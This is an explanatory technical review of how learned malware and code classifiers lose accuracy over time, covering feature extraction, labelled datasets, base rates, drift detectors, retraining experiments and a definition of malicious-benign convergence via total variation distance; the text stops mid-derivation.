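# Concept drift and concept convergence in learned malware and code classifiers

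## How learned classifiers judge code

Malware is software that harms the people whose machines it runs on, for example by stealing their passwords, encrypting their files for ransom or giving a stranger control of the computer. Antivirus products have long recognised it mainly by signatures, which are patterns that an analyst writes to match a known threat. To build a learned detector, developers gather many programs labelled "malicious" or "benign" (also called goodware), turn each program into a list of numbers, and run an algorithm that finds a rule separating the two groups. Such a rule can catch malware that no analyst has examined, which matters because so many programs are new. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites a count in which 94% of the applications on a sample of 100 million machines appeared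 on only one machine.

Learned rules lose accuracy over time for either of two reasons. In concept drift, code changes from the examples the rule was learned from, and retraining on newer code would make the rule work again. In concept convergence, malicious and benign code become so similar in the features the detector uses that no rule based on those features separates them well. Researchers have no standard name for convergence and mostly discuss it as class overlap, mimicry or irreducible error, or treat it as a form of drift.

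### One file, from arrival to verdict

Before a classifier can judge a downloaded Windows program, a mail filter, an app store's upload queue or an antivirus agent on the machine obtains a copy. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, distinguish three forms that the data then take. Raw data are the file's bytes. Attributes are facts that a parser extracts from them, such as the list of system functions the program may call. Features are the same facts rewritten as numbers in fixed positions, because most learning algorithms accept only a vector of fixed length. One position might hold 1 if the program can open a network connection and 0 if it cannot.

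In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released a large malware dataset and the code that computes each file's features, which are 2,568 numbers for a Windows executable. Their classifier is a set of decision trees that a learning program, LightGBM, built over 500 rounds. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features until it reaches a leaf, which stores a small positive or negative number. The file's score is the sum of these numbers over all the trees.

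*Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments* (Pendlebury, 2021) describes a general form of detector in which a function h assigns the vector x a real number for how well it fits the malicious class, and the detector flags the file when h(x) passes a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. With the threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier of Joyce and colleagues detected 94.48% of the malware in a test set of files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after the newest file in its training data.

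### Static features

An extractor computes static features from a file without running it. The crudest describe how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs and how random the bytes look in each stretch of the file (entropy, which compression and encryption usually raise). The extractor can also read an executable's header, which the operating system uses to load the file, to find the sizes of the file's sections, its digital signature and the functions it imports from system libraries. The EMBER2024 code searches for 76 strings and string patterns that may indicate what a program does. It also records 88 kinds of parser error and warning, because malicious files often fail to parse cleanly.

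More laborious methods recover the program's structure. A disassembler translates machine code into readable instructions, and an analysis tool can then build a control-flow graph from them. Each node in the graph is a run of instructions that execute in sequence, and each edge is a possible jump between runs. For source code, the counterpart is the syntax tree, which a parser builds from the text. A function call is one node in the tree, and its arguments are the nodes below it.

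The features a classifier can measure depend on the kind of code. An Android app is an archive with compiled code and a manifest that lists the permissions the app requests. Scripts have no executable header, only text. A web shell is a script that an intruder leaves on a web server to run commands there through ordinary web requests, and a detector may have only one short file to examine. Software packages, which are bundles of reusable code that programmers download from public indexes, hold many source files plus metadata and sometimes a script that runs at installation. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for Python packages that checks for an installation script, uses the syntax tree to count calls to 215 security-relevant functions, and matches the order of those calls against patterns such as "collect information about the machine,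 then contact the network".

Classifiers can work well with simple measurements. For files other than Windows executables, the EMBER2024 code keeps only 696 numbers, drawn from bytes, strings and general properties such as size. A classifier for Android apps that used only these numbers scored a random malicious app above a random benign one about 98.7% of the time.

Packing is the best-known obstacle to static features. A packer wraps a program inside a new one, often in compressed or encrypted form, and the wrapper restores the original only when it runs. Static features therefore describe mostly the wrapper. Legitimate developers also pack software, to shrink it or to hinder copying, so flagging every packed file would not work. Raff and Nicholas review a large study by Aghakhani and colleagues in which learned models could still tell packed malware from packed goodware, as long as the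 training data properly covered the packers in use. Code that a program fetches from a server after it starts is a harder limit, because it is not in the file at all.

### Dynamic features

Dynamic features come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine (usually a virtual one) that records the program's requests to the operating system, the files it creates, the settings it changes and its network traffic. Ceschin and colleagues illustrate the difference with *fork*, the Linux system call that starts a new process. A static feature records whether fork appears among the functions a program imports, while a dynamic feature records how many times the program called it during the run. A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything, so the sandbox can record its behaviour even when its file reveals little.

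Running programs is slow, though. Ceschin and colleagues report measurements by Nguyen and colleagues in which a classifier on raw bytes took 0.002 seconds per file, one on EMBER's static features took 0.09 seconds, and dynamic analysis took 526 seconds. The dynamic model was also less accurate than the byte-based one in that comparison, at about 85% versus about 90%. Combining the two raised accuracy to almost 93%.

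A recording also covers only what the program did during that run. Malware can test for signs of a virtual machine, such as instructions that take unusually long, and stay idle if it finds them. It may also need a particular version of Windows, another application, or commands from a server that has since gone offline. Forcing the program down other paths is of limited help, since a program with b conditional branches may have up to 2^b paths, more than a million for b = 20. Raff and Nicholas therefore treat behaviour recorded in a virtual machine as less reliable than it first appears. They also describe contextual features, which lie outside the program, such as the reputation of the address a file came from.

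### Problem space and feature space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) give a notation for this arrangement in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space Z contains the actual objects, here working programs. The feature space X contains vectors of n numbers. A feature mapping φ converts each program z to its vector x = φ(z), and the classifier uses only x.

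φ is usually not injective, so different programs can have the same vector. A byte histogram ignores byte order, so two files with the same bytes in different orders have identical histograms. Counts of function calls also lose information. Suppose one program reads a log file and uploads it as a crash report, while another reads the browser's saved passwords and uploads those. If the features count file reads and network connections but don't record which file was read, the two programs can have the same vector. EMBER2024 also hashes some features, mapping a large set of possible entries to a fixed number of slots, so unrelated entries may share a slot.

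If two programs have the same feature vector, any classifier that uses those features must give them the same score, regardless of its algorithm or how much data it was trained on. If one program is malicious and the other benign, the classifier will get one of them wrong, and only a different feature map φ can separate them.

The mapping is also not surjective, because many vectors correspond to no working program. Shuffling a file's bytes leaves its histogram unchanged but almost certainly breaks the program. It may therefore be impossible to write software that produces a given vector, and results about vectors do not automatically apply to real code.

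### M, B and the base rate

Programs in the same class vary, and many programs can share a feature vector, so it helps to treat each class as a distribution over feature vectors. Let M be the distribution for malicious programs and B the distribution for benign ones. M(x) is then the probability that a randomly drawn malicious program has the vector x. The base rate π is the share of malicious programs among all those the detector receives, so the whole stream has the distribution πM + (1 − π)B.

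A detector with a fixed threshold flags some region A of the feature space. Its detection rate is M(A), the probability that M gives to that region, and its false-positive rate is B(A). Neither depends on π. The share of alarms that are true does:

true share of alarms = πM(A) / [πM(A) + (1 − π)B(A)]

If a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate scans 10,000 files, of which 1% are malicious, it would flag 90 of the 100 malicious files and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. Of its 189 alarms, 99 (52%) would be false. More than half are false despite the low false-positive rate because benign files outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1.

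Real base rates can be far lower. Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on about 91,800 releases that appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, during 37 days in 2025. They counted 216 malicious releases, or roughly 0.24%. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 180 of them and raised 781 false alarms, so only 18.7% of its alarms were true. Tightening the limit to 0.1% cut the false alarms to 81 and raised the share of true alarms to 53%, but the detector then caught only 92 malicious releases. PyPI's maintainers have reason to prefer the tighter setting, because they have about 20 minutes a week for such reviews, and an earlier scanning pilot, which began in 2020, ended after two years because it produced too many false positives.

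Malware (M) and benign code (B) also behave differently from the classes in most other uses of machine learning. Pendlebury points out that malware authors respond to a better detector by changing their code, whereas a better sign recogniser does not cause stop signs to change. Benign code also changes as new compilers and libraries appear, though usually for reasons unrelated to the detector.

### Where labels come from

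Developers can't observe M and B directly, so they estimate them from labelled samples. Careful labelling is slow. Raff and Nicholas cite a figure of around ten hours for an expert to characterise one malicious file. Most large datasets instead use labels based on results from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues call a file benign if no product detects it on a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more products without known ties to one another do. They discard all other files.

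The files in that middle gap, which only a few products flag, are either goodware with suspicious traits or malware that is hard to recognise. Raff and Nicholas warn that dropping them inflates measured accuracy and hides the border region between the classes. Any estimate of how far M and B overlap depends on these files.

Collecting goodware is a separate difficulty, because benign programs do not spread themselves. Many studies took their samples from a fresh installation of Windows. Models trained on these samples learned to identify goodware by the string "Microsoft Windows" and classified nearly everything else as malware, a rule that fit the sample but described B poorly.

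Some labels would be open to dispute even if experts had unlimited time, because "malicious" describes a program's purpose as well as its code. A program that encrypts every document in a folder is a privacy tool if the owner started it and holds the key, but ransomware if a stranger did. An administrator's script for managing a server through the browser may do everything a web shell does; the difference is who put it there and whether the owner agreed. Montaruli and colleagues counted 13 "proof of concept" releases as malicious packages, although some sent out little more than the machine's name and operating system version, which plenty of ordinary software also sends to its maker. A code feature may capture the act of sending, but consent and intent can't be reliably determined from the code.

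### The main datasets

Research on how detectors age often uses five datasets, including *BODMAS* and *KronoDroid*. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues built *BODMAS* from Windows files in a security company's database, specifically to study change over time. Guerra-Manzanares, Bahsi and Nõmm (2021) built *KronoDroid* for the same purpose, covering Android's whole history to that point, and ran apps on both an emulator and a real device.

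| Dataset | What it holds | Dates of the samples | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files, with 581 malware families | Malware August 2019 to September 2020; goodware from 2007 on | Yang and colleagues |
| EMBER2024 | 3,238,315 files in six formats: three kinds of Windows program, Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs | September 2023 to December 2024 | Joyce and colleagues |
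| KronoDroid | 489 static and dynamic features of Android apps: 28,745 malicious and 35,246 benign on the emulator, 41,382 and 36,755 on the device | 2008 to 2020 | Guerra-Manzanares and colleagues |
| DREBIN | Malicious Android apps, with static attributes | No record of when each sample appeared | Ceschin and colleagues |
| AndroZoo | Android apps from several sources, about 18% of them malicious | Many years; one subset used in experiments spans 2016 to 2018 | Ceschin and colleagues |

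DREBIN's missing dates are a serious limitation because researchers can't train a classifier on older samples and test it on newer ones. EMBER2024 supports this kind of test best, with 50,500 files for each of 64 weeks. It also has a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first.

Copyright limits what researchers can test with these collections. BODMAS includes the malicious programs but only feature vectors for the goodware, and EMBER2024 supplies vectors and file fingerprints, with code for downloading the originals from VirusTotal. A researcher who wants to try a new φ on benign software must first obtain the software again. The proportion of malware in a collection also affects how many alarms are correct. Apart from its challenge set, EMBER2024 is half malware by design, so its classifier's 94.48% detection rate and 1% false-positive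 rate mean that about 99 alarms in 100 are correct. At PyPI's base rate, the same detection and false-positive rates would make about 18 in 100 correct.

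## Concept drift: definitions, evidence and detectors

A trained detector's rule stays fixed, but the programs it classifies keep changing. Malicious code (M), benign code (B) and the base rate (π) can each diverge from the training data. Statisticians call any such mismatch dataset shift and classify it by which part of the data's distribution has changed.

### Three types of dataset shift

Let x be a program's feature vector and y its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features and label. It equals P(x) × P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the features. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes three types of shift and gives a malware example of each.

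Covariate shift is a change in P(x), such as certain system calls becoming more or less common over the years. Label shift is a change in P(y), such as a rise in the share of apps that are malicious. The remaining type is a change in P(y|x), where programs with the same features become more or less likely to be malicious. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks just like benign apps in the feature space. Feature vectors that used to occur only in goodware would then occur in both classes.

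The types of drift are hard to separate because P(y|x) depends on M, B and π, so a label shift, which changes π, also changes P(y|x). The earlier formula for the true share of alarms gives P(malicious | x) when the single vector x replaces the region A. Suppose a vector is ten times as common among malware as among goodware. If half of all incoming programs are malicious, a program with that vector has about a 91% probability of being malicious. If the base rate falls to 1%, the probability drops to about 9%, although neither class has changed.

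With a finite sample, researchers often can't tell how much of a detector's error each type of shift caused. Barbero and colleagues, and Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) in *ADAPT*, say this is why security researchers call all three types "concept drift", and both papers do the same. The term therefore covers problems with different remedies. A label shift may require only a new threshold. If malware starts to use functions that goodware rarely uses, a newly trained model can learn the new pattern. But if a new family looks exactly like goodware, the classes have converged, and a newly trained model would not help.

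### Real and virtual drift

Researchers also distinguish "real" from "virtual" drift, but they apply these words to the same events in opposite ways. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) classes changes in malware as virtual drift, because the data distribution changes but the concept does not. Alam and colleagues call the evolving behaviour of malware real drift, because it alters the relationship between features and labels. They use "virtual" for the effects of new system functions and new functionality in benign apps. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) calls drift virtual when a known malware family changes its code or behaviour, and real when a new family appears.

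Singh and Alam disagree because they mean different things by "concept." Singh and colleagues appear to mean the definition of malware. A program that steals passwords was malicious in 2005 and is malicious today, whatever its code looks like, so new versions only add examples of the same concept. Alam and colleagues mean P(y|x), the relationship that a classifier estimates. The classifier receives only a feature vector, and the right label for that vector can change when different programs come to share it. Singh and colleagues also use this second meaning later in their paper, where they call any observable change in P(y|x) real drift.

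The two views agree as long as no feature vector occurs in both classes. If malware moves into a region of the feature space that contains no goodware, every program there is malicious, so P(y|x) is 1 throughout the region and only P(x) has changed. The drift is virtual on either view. Now suppose that half of all programs are malicious and that one vector occurs in both classes, with a probability of 0.01 among goodware and 0.001 among malware. A program with that vector has about a 9% probability of being malicious. If malware authors change their code so that the vector becomes as common in malware as in goodware, that probability rises to 50%. This is real drift in the sense of P(y|x), even though nobody has redefined malware.

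The same calculation is a reason not to classify drift by who caused it. A change in B(x) alters P(y|x) just as a change in M(x) does, so updates to benign apps can cause real drift. A new malware family whose features are unlike those of any goodware does not change P(y|x), so it causes virtual drift. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by distinguishing "inter-class" drift, which comes from new malware families or changes in how common each family is, from "intra-class" drift, which comes from new variants or obfuscation within a class. These terms describe the event without specifying its effect on P(y|x).

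### Testing in time order

To measure how a detector ages, a researcher has to train it on older programs and test it on newer ones. Many studies instead pool the samples from all years and pick a random 80% for training. If a malware family first appeared in June and has 100 samples in the collection, about 80 of them will land in the training set, and the test will measure how well the model recognises a family it was trained on. A detector trained in May would have had none of those samples. A random split also leaks information about new compilers and libraries in goodware into the training set.

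*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2019) sets three conditions for a fair test. First, every training sample must be older than every test sample. Second, malicious and benign samples must come from the same period. Otherwise, a model could separate the classes by signs of age, such as a library version that only newer programs use. BODMAS carries this risk because its benign samples go back much further than its malware. Third, the proportion of malware in the test data, π, must be realistic, because it affects what fraction of alarms are correct.

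They also proposed a score that summarises performance over time. If f(k) is the value of some metric in period k, the area under time over N periods is

AUT(f, N) = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

A common choice for f is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.8.

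These corrections can overturn a result. DroidEvolver is an Android malware detector that updates itself using its own predictions. Alam and colleagues report that its performance fell sharply when later researchers corrected biases in its evaluation, including an unrealistic ratio of goodware to malware.

Ordering samples by time also depends on accurate dates. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) compared the compilation date in each Windows file's header with the date of its first submission to VirusTotal. It discarded about 10% of the files as inconsistent, including some with a compilation date later than their submission. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) used Android samples from KronoDroid and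 accepted any date from 2000 to 2025. The earliest sample in one of its families is dated 1 January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

### How much accuracy detectors lose

Sabbah and colleagues tested the same algorithms with and without regard to time. With a random 80/20 split of KronoDroid's real-device data, seven algorithms reached accuracies of 93% to 98% on static features. The researchers then trained each model on a single year between 2008 and 2020 and tested it on the other years. The scores of a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, varied widely and were least reliable when the training year was early (2008 to 2013) and the test year was late.

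Some of that variation came from the changing mix of classes, because some years in KronoDroid contain far more malware than goodware and others far less. Sabbah and colleagues balanced the classes by dropping samples from the larger one and generating synthetic samples for the smaller. This made the scores more consistent, especially on data from real devices, but they still changed with the year. The design is a limited measure of ageing because it includes tests on years before the training year, which doesn't happen in deployment, and because the researchers left the algorithms at their default settings.

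Their results on a second dataset, Troid, show how class imbalance can make accuracy misleading. The researchers turned 4,457 benign and 566 malicious apps into images, and several neural networks classified them with 88% to 89% accuracy but an F1 score of 0.47. The networks may have learned almost nothing about malware, because a program that labelled every app benign would have an accuracy of 88.7% and, if one averages F1 over the two classes, the same F1 score.

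Sabbah and colleagues also cite two measurements of decay over shorter periods. Chen and colleagues trained an Android classifier on a year of data, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of new samples. Qian and colleagues tested the Drebin detector on three sets of apps in time order, and its score fell from 0.813 to 0.616. Qian and colleagues' own system, which uses a large language model to interpret the security-critical parts of an app's code, stayed at around 0.9. Language models did less well when Sabbah and colleagues gave them only numerical features. Two models received 30 labelled feature vectors from one year and classified ten apps from each of the other years. The results were promising but still showed drift, and with ten apps per test, one mistake changes the accuracy by ten percentage points.

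Even regular retraining may not keep up with drift. Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on EMBER2024 to tell individual malware families from goodware, retrained them every two months and tested each tree on data from the following two months. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four of the families, but for the wacatac family it fell to 60% in the middle of the year. The cause can't be determined from this test. Wacatac may have changed too quickly for a two-month schedule, or it may have come to resemble goodware in the ten features the trees used.

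Most of the decay in performance seems to come from malware. Alam and colleagues tracked the probability that two kinds of model assigned to the correct class on two Android datasets, and found it was consistently lower for malware than for benign apps. Kalný and colleagues cite a study by Chow and colleagues that found benign apps had very little effect on the loss of performance.

The size of a shift does not reliably predict how much accuracy a classifier loses. Alam and colleagues estimated covariate shift with an optimal-transport distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Over the first year of testing, the distance from the training data grew on both Android datasets. It grew more on Drebin's large feature set than on APIGraph's compact one, but the loss of accuracy followed the distance more consistently on APIGraph.

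Singh and colleagues found almost no drift in three Windows malware families, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient, using more than 3,500 samples from several years. An antivirus company had already unpacked the files, and the researchers counted pairs of adjacent instructions in the disassembled code. The similarity between later samples and an early one stayed level, whereas steady change in the code would have reduced it. Retraining also made little difference. A decision tree scored 99.78% after training on older samples and 99.69% after training on newer ones, and a support vector machine (SVM, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes) scored 99.87% and 99.95%. Only a nearest-neighbour classifier changed much, falling from 70.77% to 44.87% with the newer data.

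Singh and colleagues suggest an explanation based on three ways in which malware evolves: programmers add functions and fix bugs, compilers and libraries change, and packers automatically generate new disguises. Packing produces most of the variety, so the unpacked code may have changed very little. The amount of drift would then depend heavily on the feature mapping φ.

But the evidence for this is thin. About 81% of the Agent samples carry one of three timestamps, and Singh and colleagues infer that many samples are repackaged copies of a few original programs. Such copies would look stable even if malware in general were changing. The goodware consisted of Windows XP system libraries, which are probably easy to tell from malware in any year. Singh and colleagues warn against extending the result to most malware.

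### Detectors that reject single predictions

Tracking a classifier's accuracy is the obvious way to notice drift, but it requires correct labels for new programs. Alam and colleagues explain that these labels arrive late because sandboxes have long queues and human analysts are even scarcer. Drift detectors therefore look for signs of change in the unlabelled data, and some do so for one program at a time.

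Jordaney and colleagues introduced one such method, Transcend, in 2017. Barbero and colleagues analysed its theory and built a faster version, Transcendent. Both use conformal evaluation, which measures how unusual a program is for the class that the classifier has assigned it to:

1. The classifier assigns a new program to a class, for example "malicious".
2. A nonconformity measure gives the program a score for how much it differs from past examples of that class. If the classifier works by finding the nearest class average, the score can be the distance to that average.
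3. The evaluator computes the same kind of score for every past example of the class, comparing each one with the rest.
4. The program's p-value is the share of past examples whose scores are at least as high as its own.
5. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the system rejects the prediction and sets the program aside for an analyst.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 malicious programs, and 20 of them have scores at least as high as the new program's. The new program's p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so it would be rejected at a threshold of 0.05. The rejection means only that the training data are a poor basis for calling the program malicious, and it may still be malicious.

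The operator sets the thresholds using predictions already known to be right or wrong. If wrong predictions mostly have low p-values and right ones mostly have high p-values, a threshold between them will remove many errors and few correct predictions. If the two groups overlap, the nonconformity measure does not suit the data. A stricter threshold sends more programs to the analysts, so the right setting depends on how many they can examine.

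A prediction's credibility is the p-value for the predicted class. Its confidence is one minus the highest p-value for any other class. If a program has p-values of 0.32 for one class and 0.08 for the other, the prediction of the first class has a credibility of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.92. Low credibility is the sign of drift. The method is based on conformal prediction, whose guarantees hold only if new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A program that resembles none of the known classes suggests that the source has changed.

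The original Transcend was too slow for practical use because it recomputed the scores with each training example left out in turn. Transcendent can set aside part of the training data and score new programs against that part alone, or repeat this over several divisions of the data and combine the results. Barbero and colleagues tested it on Android apps from 2014 to 2019 and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

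Whether the system rejects new malware depends heavily on the nonconformity measure. For an SVM, Barbero and colleagues use closeness to the boundary between the classes, so a program far from the boundary counts as typical. New malware may land far on the benign side, among ordinary goodware, where it would get a high p-value and the system would accept it as benign.

DREAM, the system of He and colleagues, detects drift by comparing a classifier's prediction from a program's feature vector with its prediction from a reconstruction of that vector. The reconstruction comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the vector into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. He and colleagues train the autoencoder so that parts of the compressed version correspond to behaviours an analyst can name, such as remote control or stealthy downloading. If the program resembles the training data,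 the two predictions should be similar. A large difference suggests that the compressed version has lost information the classifier uses, and DREAM treats that as drift.

He et al. designed this check to fix two weaknesses they saw in earlier detectors. CADE also uses an autoencoder, but it measures distances between programs without taking the classifier into account, so it may react to changes that don't affect predictions and miss others that do. Unlike DREAM, CADE and Transcendent also need training data, or scores computed from it, while they run, which is awkward for a detector installed on many machines.

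In tests on two malware datasets and three classifiers, DREAM beat Transcendent, CADE and a third detector by averages of 11.5% to 13.6% in AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen drifting sample higher than a non-drifting one. DREAM also lets analysts correct both the label and the named behaviours before the classifier retrains. Compared with ordinary retraining, this raised the F1 score by 168.4% when analysts could examine 10 samples, but by only 6.0% when they could examine 100. He and colleagues focused on assigning malware to the right family and on families absent from the training data, rather than on telling malware from goodware.

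### Detectors that compare batches

Other methods test whether a whole batch of programs differs from the one before it. Mishra and Stamp (2025) use clustering for this in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*. They sort the samples of one malware family by date and divide them into batches of 50. The MiniBatch K-Means algorithm then groups the samples in the first and second batches into clusters of similar vectors, followed by those in the second and third batches, and so on.

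The silhouette coefficient measures how distinct the clusters are. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A sample with a = 2 and b = 8 has a coefficient of 0.75, which means it fits its cluster well. A value near 0 means the sample is about as close to another cluster as to its own. Mishra and Stamp average the coefficient over all samples in each pair of batches and infer drift when the average changes by more than 0.05 from one pair to the next. The method should work best for sudden changes. If a family changed at a constant pace, each pair of batches might form equally distinct clusters, and the average would barely change.

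Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared this method with two others. Their proposal uses a one-class SVM, which learns the region containing most of the samples in a single batch and treats anything outside it as an outlier. The detector computes the ratio of outliers to inliers in each new batch and raises an alarm if the ratio has changed by more than a set amount. For example, if the number of outliers rises from 5 to 20 between two batches of 50 samples, the ratio rises from 0.11 (5/45) to 0.67 (20/30). After an alarm, the detector learns a new region from the latest batch.

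The third method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two vectors from nearly 0 (far apart) to 1 (identical). In simplified form,

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

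If the batches come from the same distribution, samples are about as similar across batches as within them, and the MMD is close to 0. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the test pools the samples, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new batches and recomputes the MMD. The p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the original. The test reports drift if the p-value is at or below the chosen significance level.

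All three methods work without labels only in a limited sense, because every batch in these experiments held samples from one malware family. Somebody had already identified the samples as malware and named the family. A deployed detector receives an unsorted mixture of malware and goodware. A change in that mixture could come from M, B or π, and many such changes would not harm the classifier.

Kalný and colleagues compare decision trees trained on each two-month window of EMBER2024. Each tree uses only ten features and at most six levels of tests. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if feature 3 is above this value and feature 7 is below that one, the file belongs to the family". Each rule adds to a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's share of the rule's conditions. Drift should show up as a change in these weights from one window to the next. An analyst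 can also read the rules to see what has changed.

The test used the dataset's six largest malware families and measured whether changes in the rules went along with changes in accuracy in the next window. The measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. When the trees separated one malware family from another, the best comparison of weights had an average correlation of 0.419. Transcendent's rejection rate had an average correlation of 0.230 in the same test, or −0.079 in its other version, though Transcendent did better on some pairs of families.

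For the task most detectors face, telling malware from goodware, the signal was weak. The best average correlation was only about 0.22 in absolute value, and the sign varied. One measure of change had a correlation of 0.8 with the accuracy change for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu, so a large change in the rules could precede either a rise or a fall in accuracy. Kalný and colleagues suggest that the stable features of goodware mask changes in the malware. Two-week windows gave even weaker results, with a best average of 0.109. The dataset spans 64 weeks, so each two-month correlation probably uses only a handful of windows, and even high values may be due to chance.

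### Retraining when a detector raises an alarm

A drift detector is useful if it shows when retraining is worthwhile. Mishra and Stamp tested theirs on five Android malware families from KronoDroid, with about 23,000 samples in 423 batches. Each classifier had to distinguish samples of one family, which arrived in date order, from samples of another. Retraining at every batch required 423 models per algorithm. Retraining only after an alarm required 256, or 39% fewer, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The reduction in models ranged from 31% for the Malap family to 49% for Boxer.

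In August 2026, Berruz Chungata and colleagues published a larger comparison on the same five families. They formed 20 ordered pairs, with one family drifting and the other as a fixed control. For each pair they trained four kinds of classifier: a random forest, an SVM, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another) and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network). Each batch of the drifting family had 50 samples, the first 30 for training and the last 20 for testing. The control family's 30 training and 20 test samples were the same every time.

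They ran every combination of pair and classifier in three ways. In 80 experiments, they trained a static model on the first batch and never changed it. In another 80, they retrained periodically, producing a new model for every batch. In the remaining 240, they replaced the model only when a drift detector raised an alarm, with 80 experiments for each of the three detectors.

The perceptron had the highest average accuracy under periodic retraining. Its results are below, with each detector set to balance accuracy against the number of retrainings.

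| Strategy | Average accuracy | Retrainings per 100 under periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5% | 0 |
| Periodic | 96.7% | 100 |
| After an alarm from clustering | 94.8% | about 42 |
| After an alarm from the one-class SVM | 94.9% | about 35 |
| After an alarm from MMD | 93.8% | about 31 |

The other classifiers followed the same pattern. The worst average under periodic retraining, 93.3% for XGBoost, was higher than the best static average, 84.2% for the SVM. Retraining helped greatly when Malap drifted against Agent, but only marginally when Airpush drifted against Boxer. Averaged over all classifiers, the one-class SVM had the best accuracy of the three detectors and needed about as few retrainings as MMD. It was also by far the fastest, because it learns a new region only after an alarm.

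The static figure makes the old models look better than they were on the drifting family, because half of every test consisted of the same 20 control samples, which did not drift. If the perceptron classified all 20 correctly, an overall accuracy of 82.5% means it recognised only about 65% of the drifting family.

The way the models were tuned also exaggerates the value of retraining. For every model, the researchers tried 100 configurations and kept the one that scored best on the test samples of that model's own batch. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on performance but argue that it affects all three strategies similarly. However, a periodically retrained model is always tested on the samples used to choose its configuration, whereas a static model is tested on such samples only in the first batch. Part of the gap between 82.5% and 96.7% therefore comes from the tuning.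 The researchers also chose the detectors' settings after seeing which ones gave the best trade-offs, which an operator could not know in advance.

Mishra and Stamp's results suggest that tuning matters. In their experiments on the same five families, the perceptron was clearly the worst of the four classifiers, and they attributed this to the small amount of training data. The later study gave each model only slightly more data but tuned it far more heavily, and there the perceptron was the best classifier under periodic retraining.

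Both studies also assume that correct labels are available immediately, since each new model learns from the batch it is about to classify. Neither includes goodware, so the results concern only confusion between malware families, and an operator can't derive a detection or false-positive rate from them.

Both studies also lack a comparison between retraining after an alarm and retraining the same number of times on a fixed schedule. Retraining after an alarm kept most of the accuracy with far fewer models, but retraining at every second or third batch, with no drift detector, might have done the same. The comparison is needed to find out how much the alarms themselves contribute.

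## Concept convergence: when malicious and benign code look alike

"Concept convergence" is not a standard term for malicious and benign code growing alike in a detector's features. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) coined it in *Understanding NPM Malicious Package Detection*, which tested detectors on packages from npm, the public index of JavaScript code. They used it for malware that had become statistically indistinguishable from benign packages in feature space. The paper gives no formula for concept convergence, but the total variation distance can serve as one.

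### Definition

The total variation distance (TV) between the malicious and benign distributions, M and B, is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one region A of the feature space:

TV(M, B) = max over all regions A of |M(A) − B(A)|

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a detector records only whether a package runs a script at installation, and 70% of malicious packages do so but only 20% of benign ones. TV is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If malware authors reduce their use of install scripts to 30% of packages, TV falls to 0.1.

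Malicious and benign code converge on a feature set between two dates if the total variation distance between their feature distributions, TV(M, B), is lower at the later date. This definition doesn't depend on a classifier, so a drop in a detector's accuracy is not in itself convergence. A change in either class can cause convergence. For example, benign code would converge on malicious code if ordinary developers began to obfuscate their code. Convergence is also a change over time, so classes that have always overlapped because the features are poor have not converged.

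### The lowest possible error

Total variation distance (TV) determines the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on the given features. Suppose half of the programs in a stream are malicious and a detector flags those in the region A.

1. The detector misses a share 1 − M(A) of the malware and wrongly flags a share B(A) of the goodware.
2. Each class makes up half of the stream, so the error rate is ½[1 − M(A)] + ½B(A), which equals ½ − ½[M(A) − B(A)].
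3. The error is smallest where M(A) − B(A) is largest, and the largest value of that difference is TV(M, B).

Therefore, with equal class sizes,

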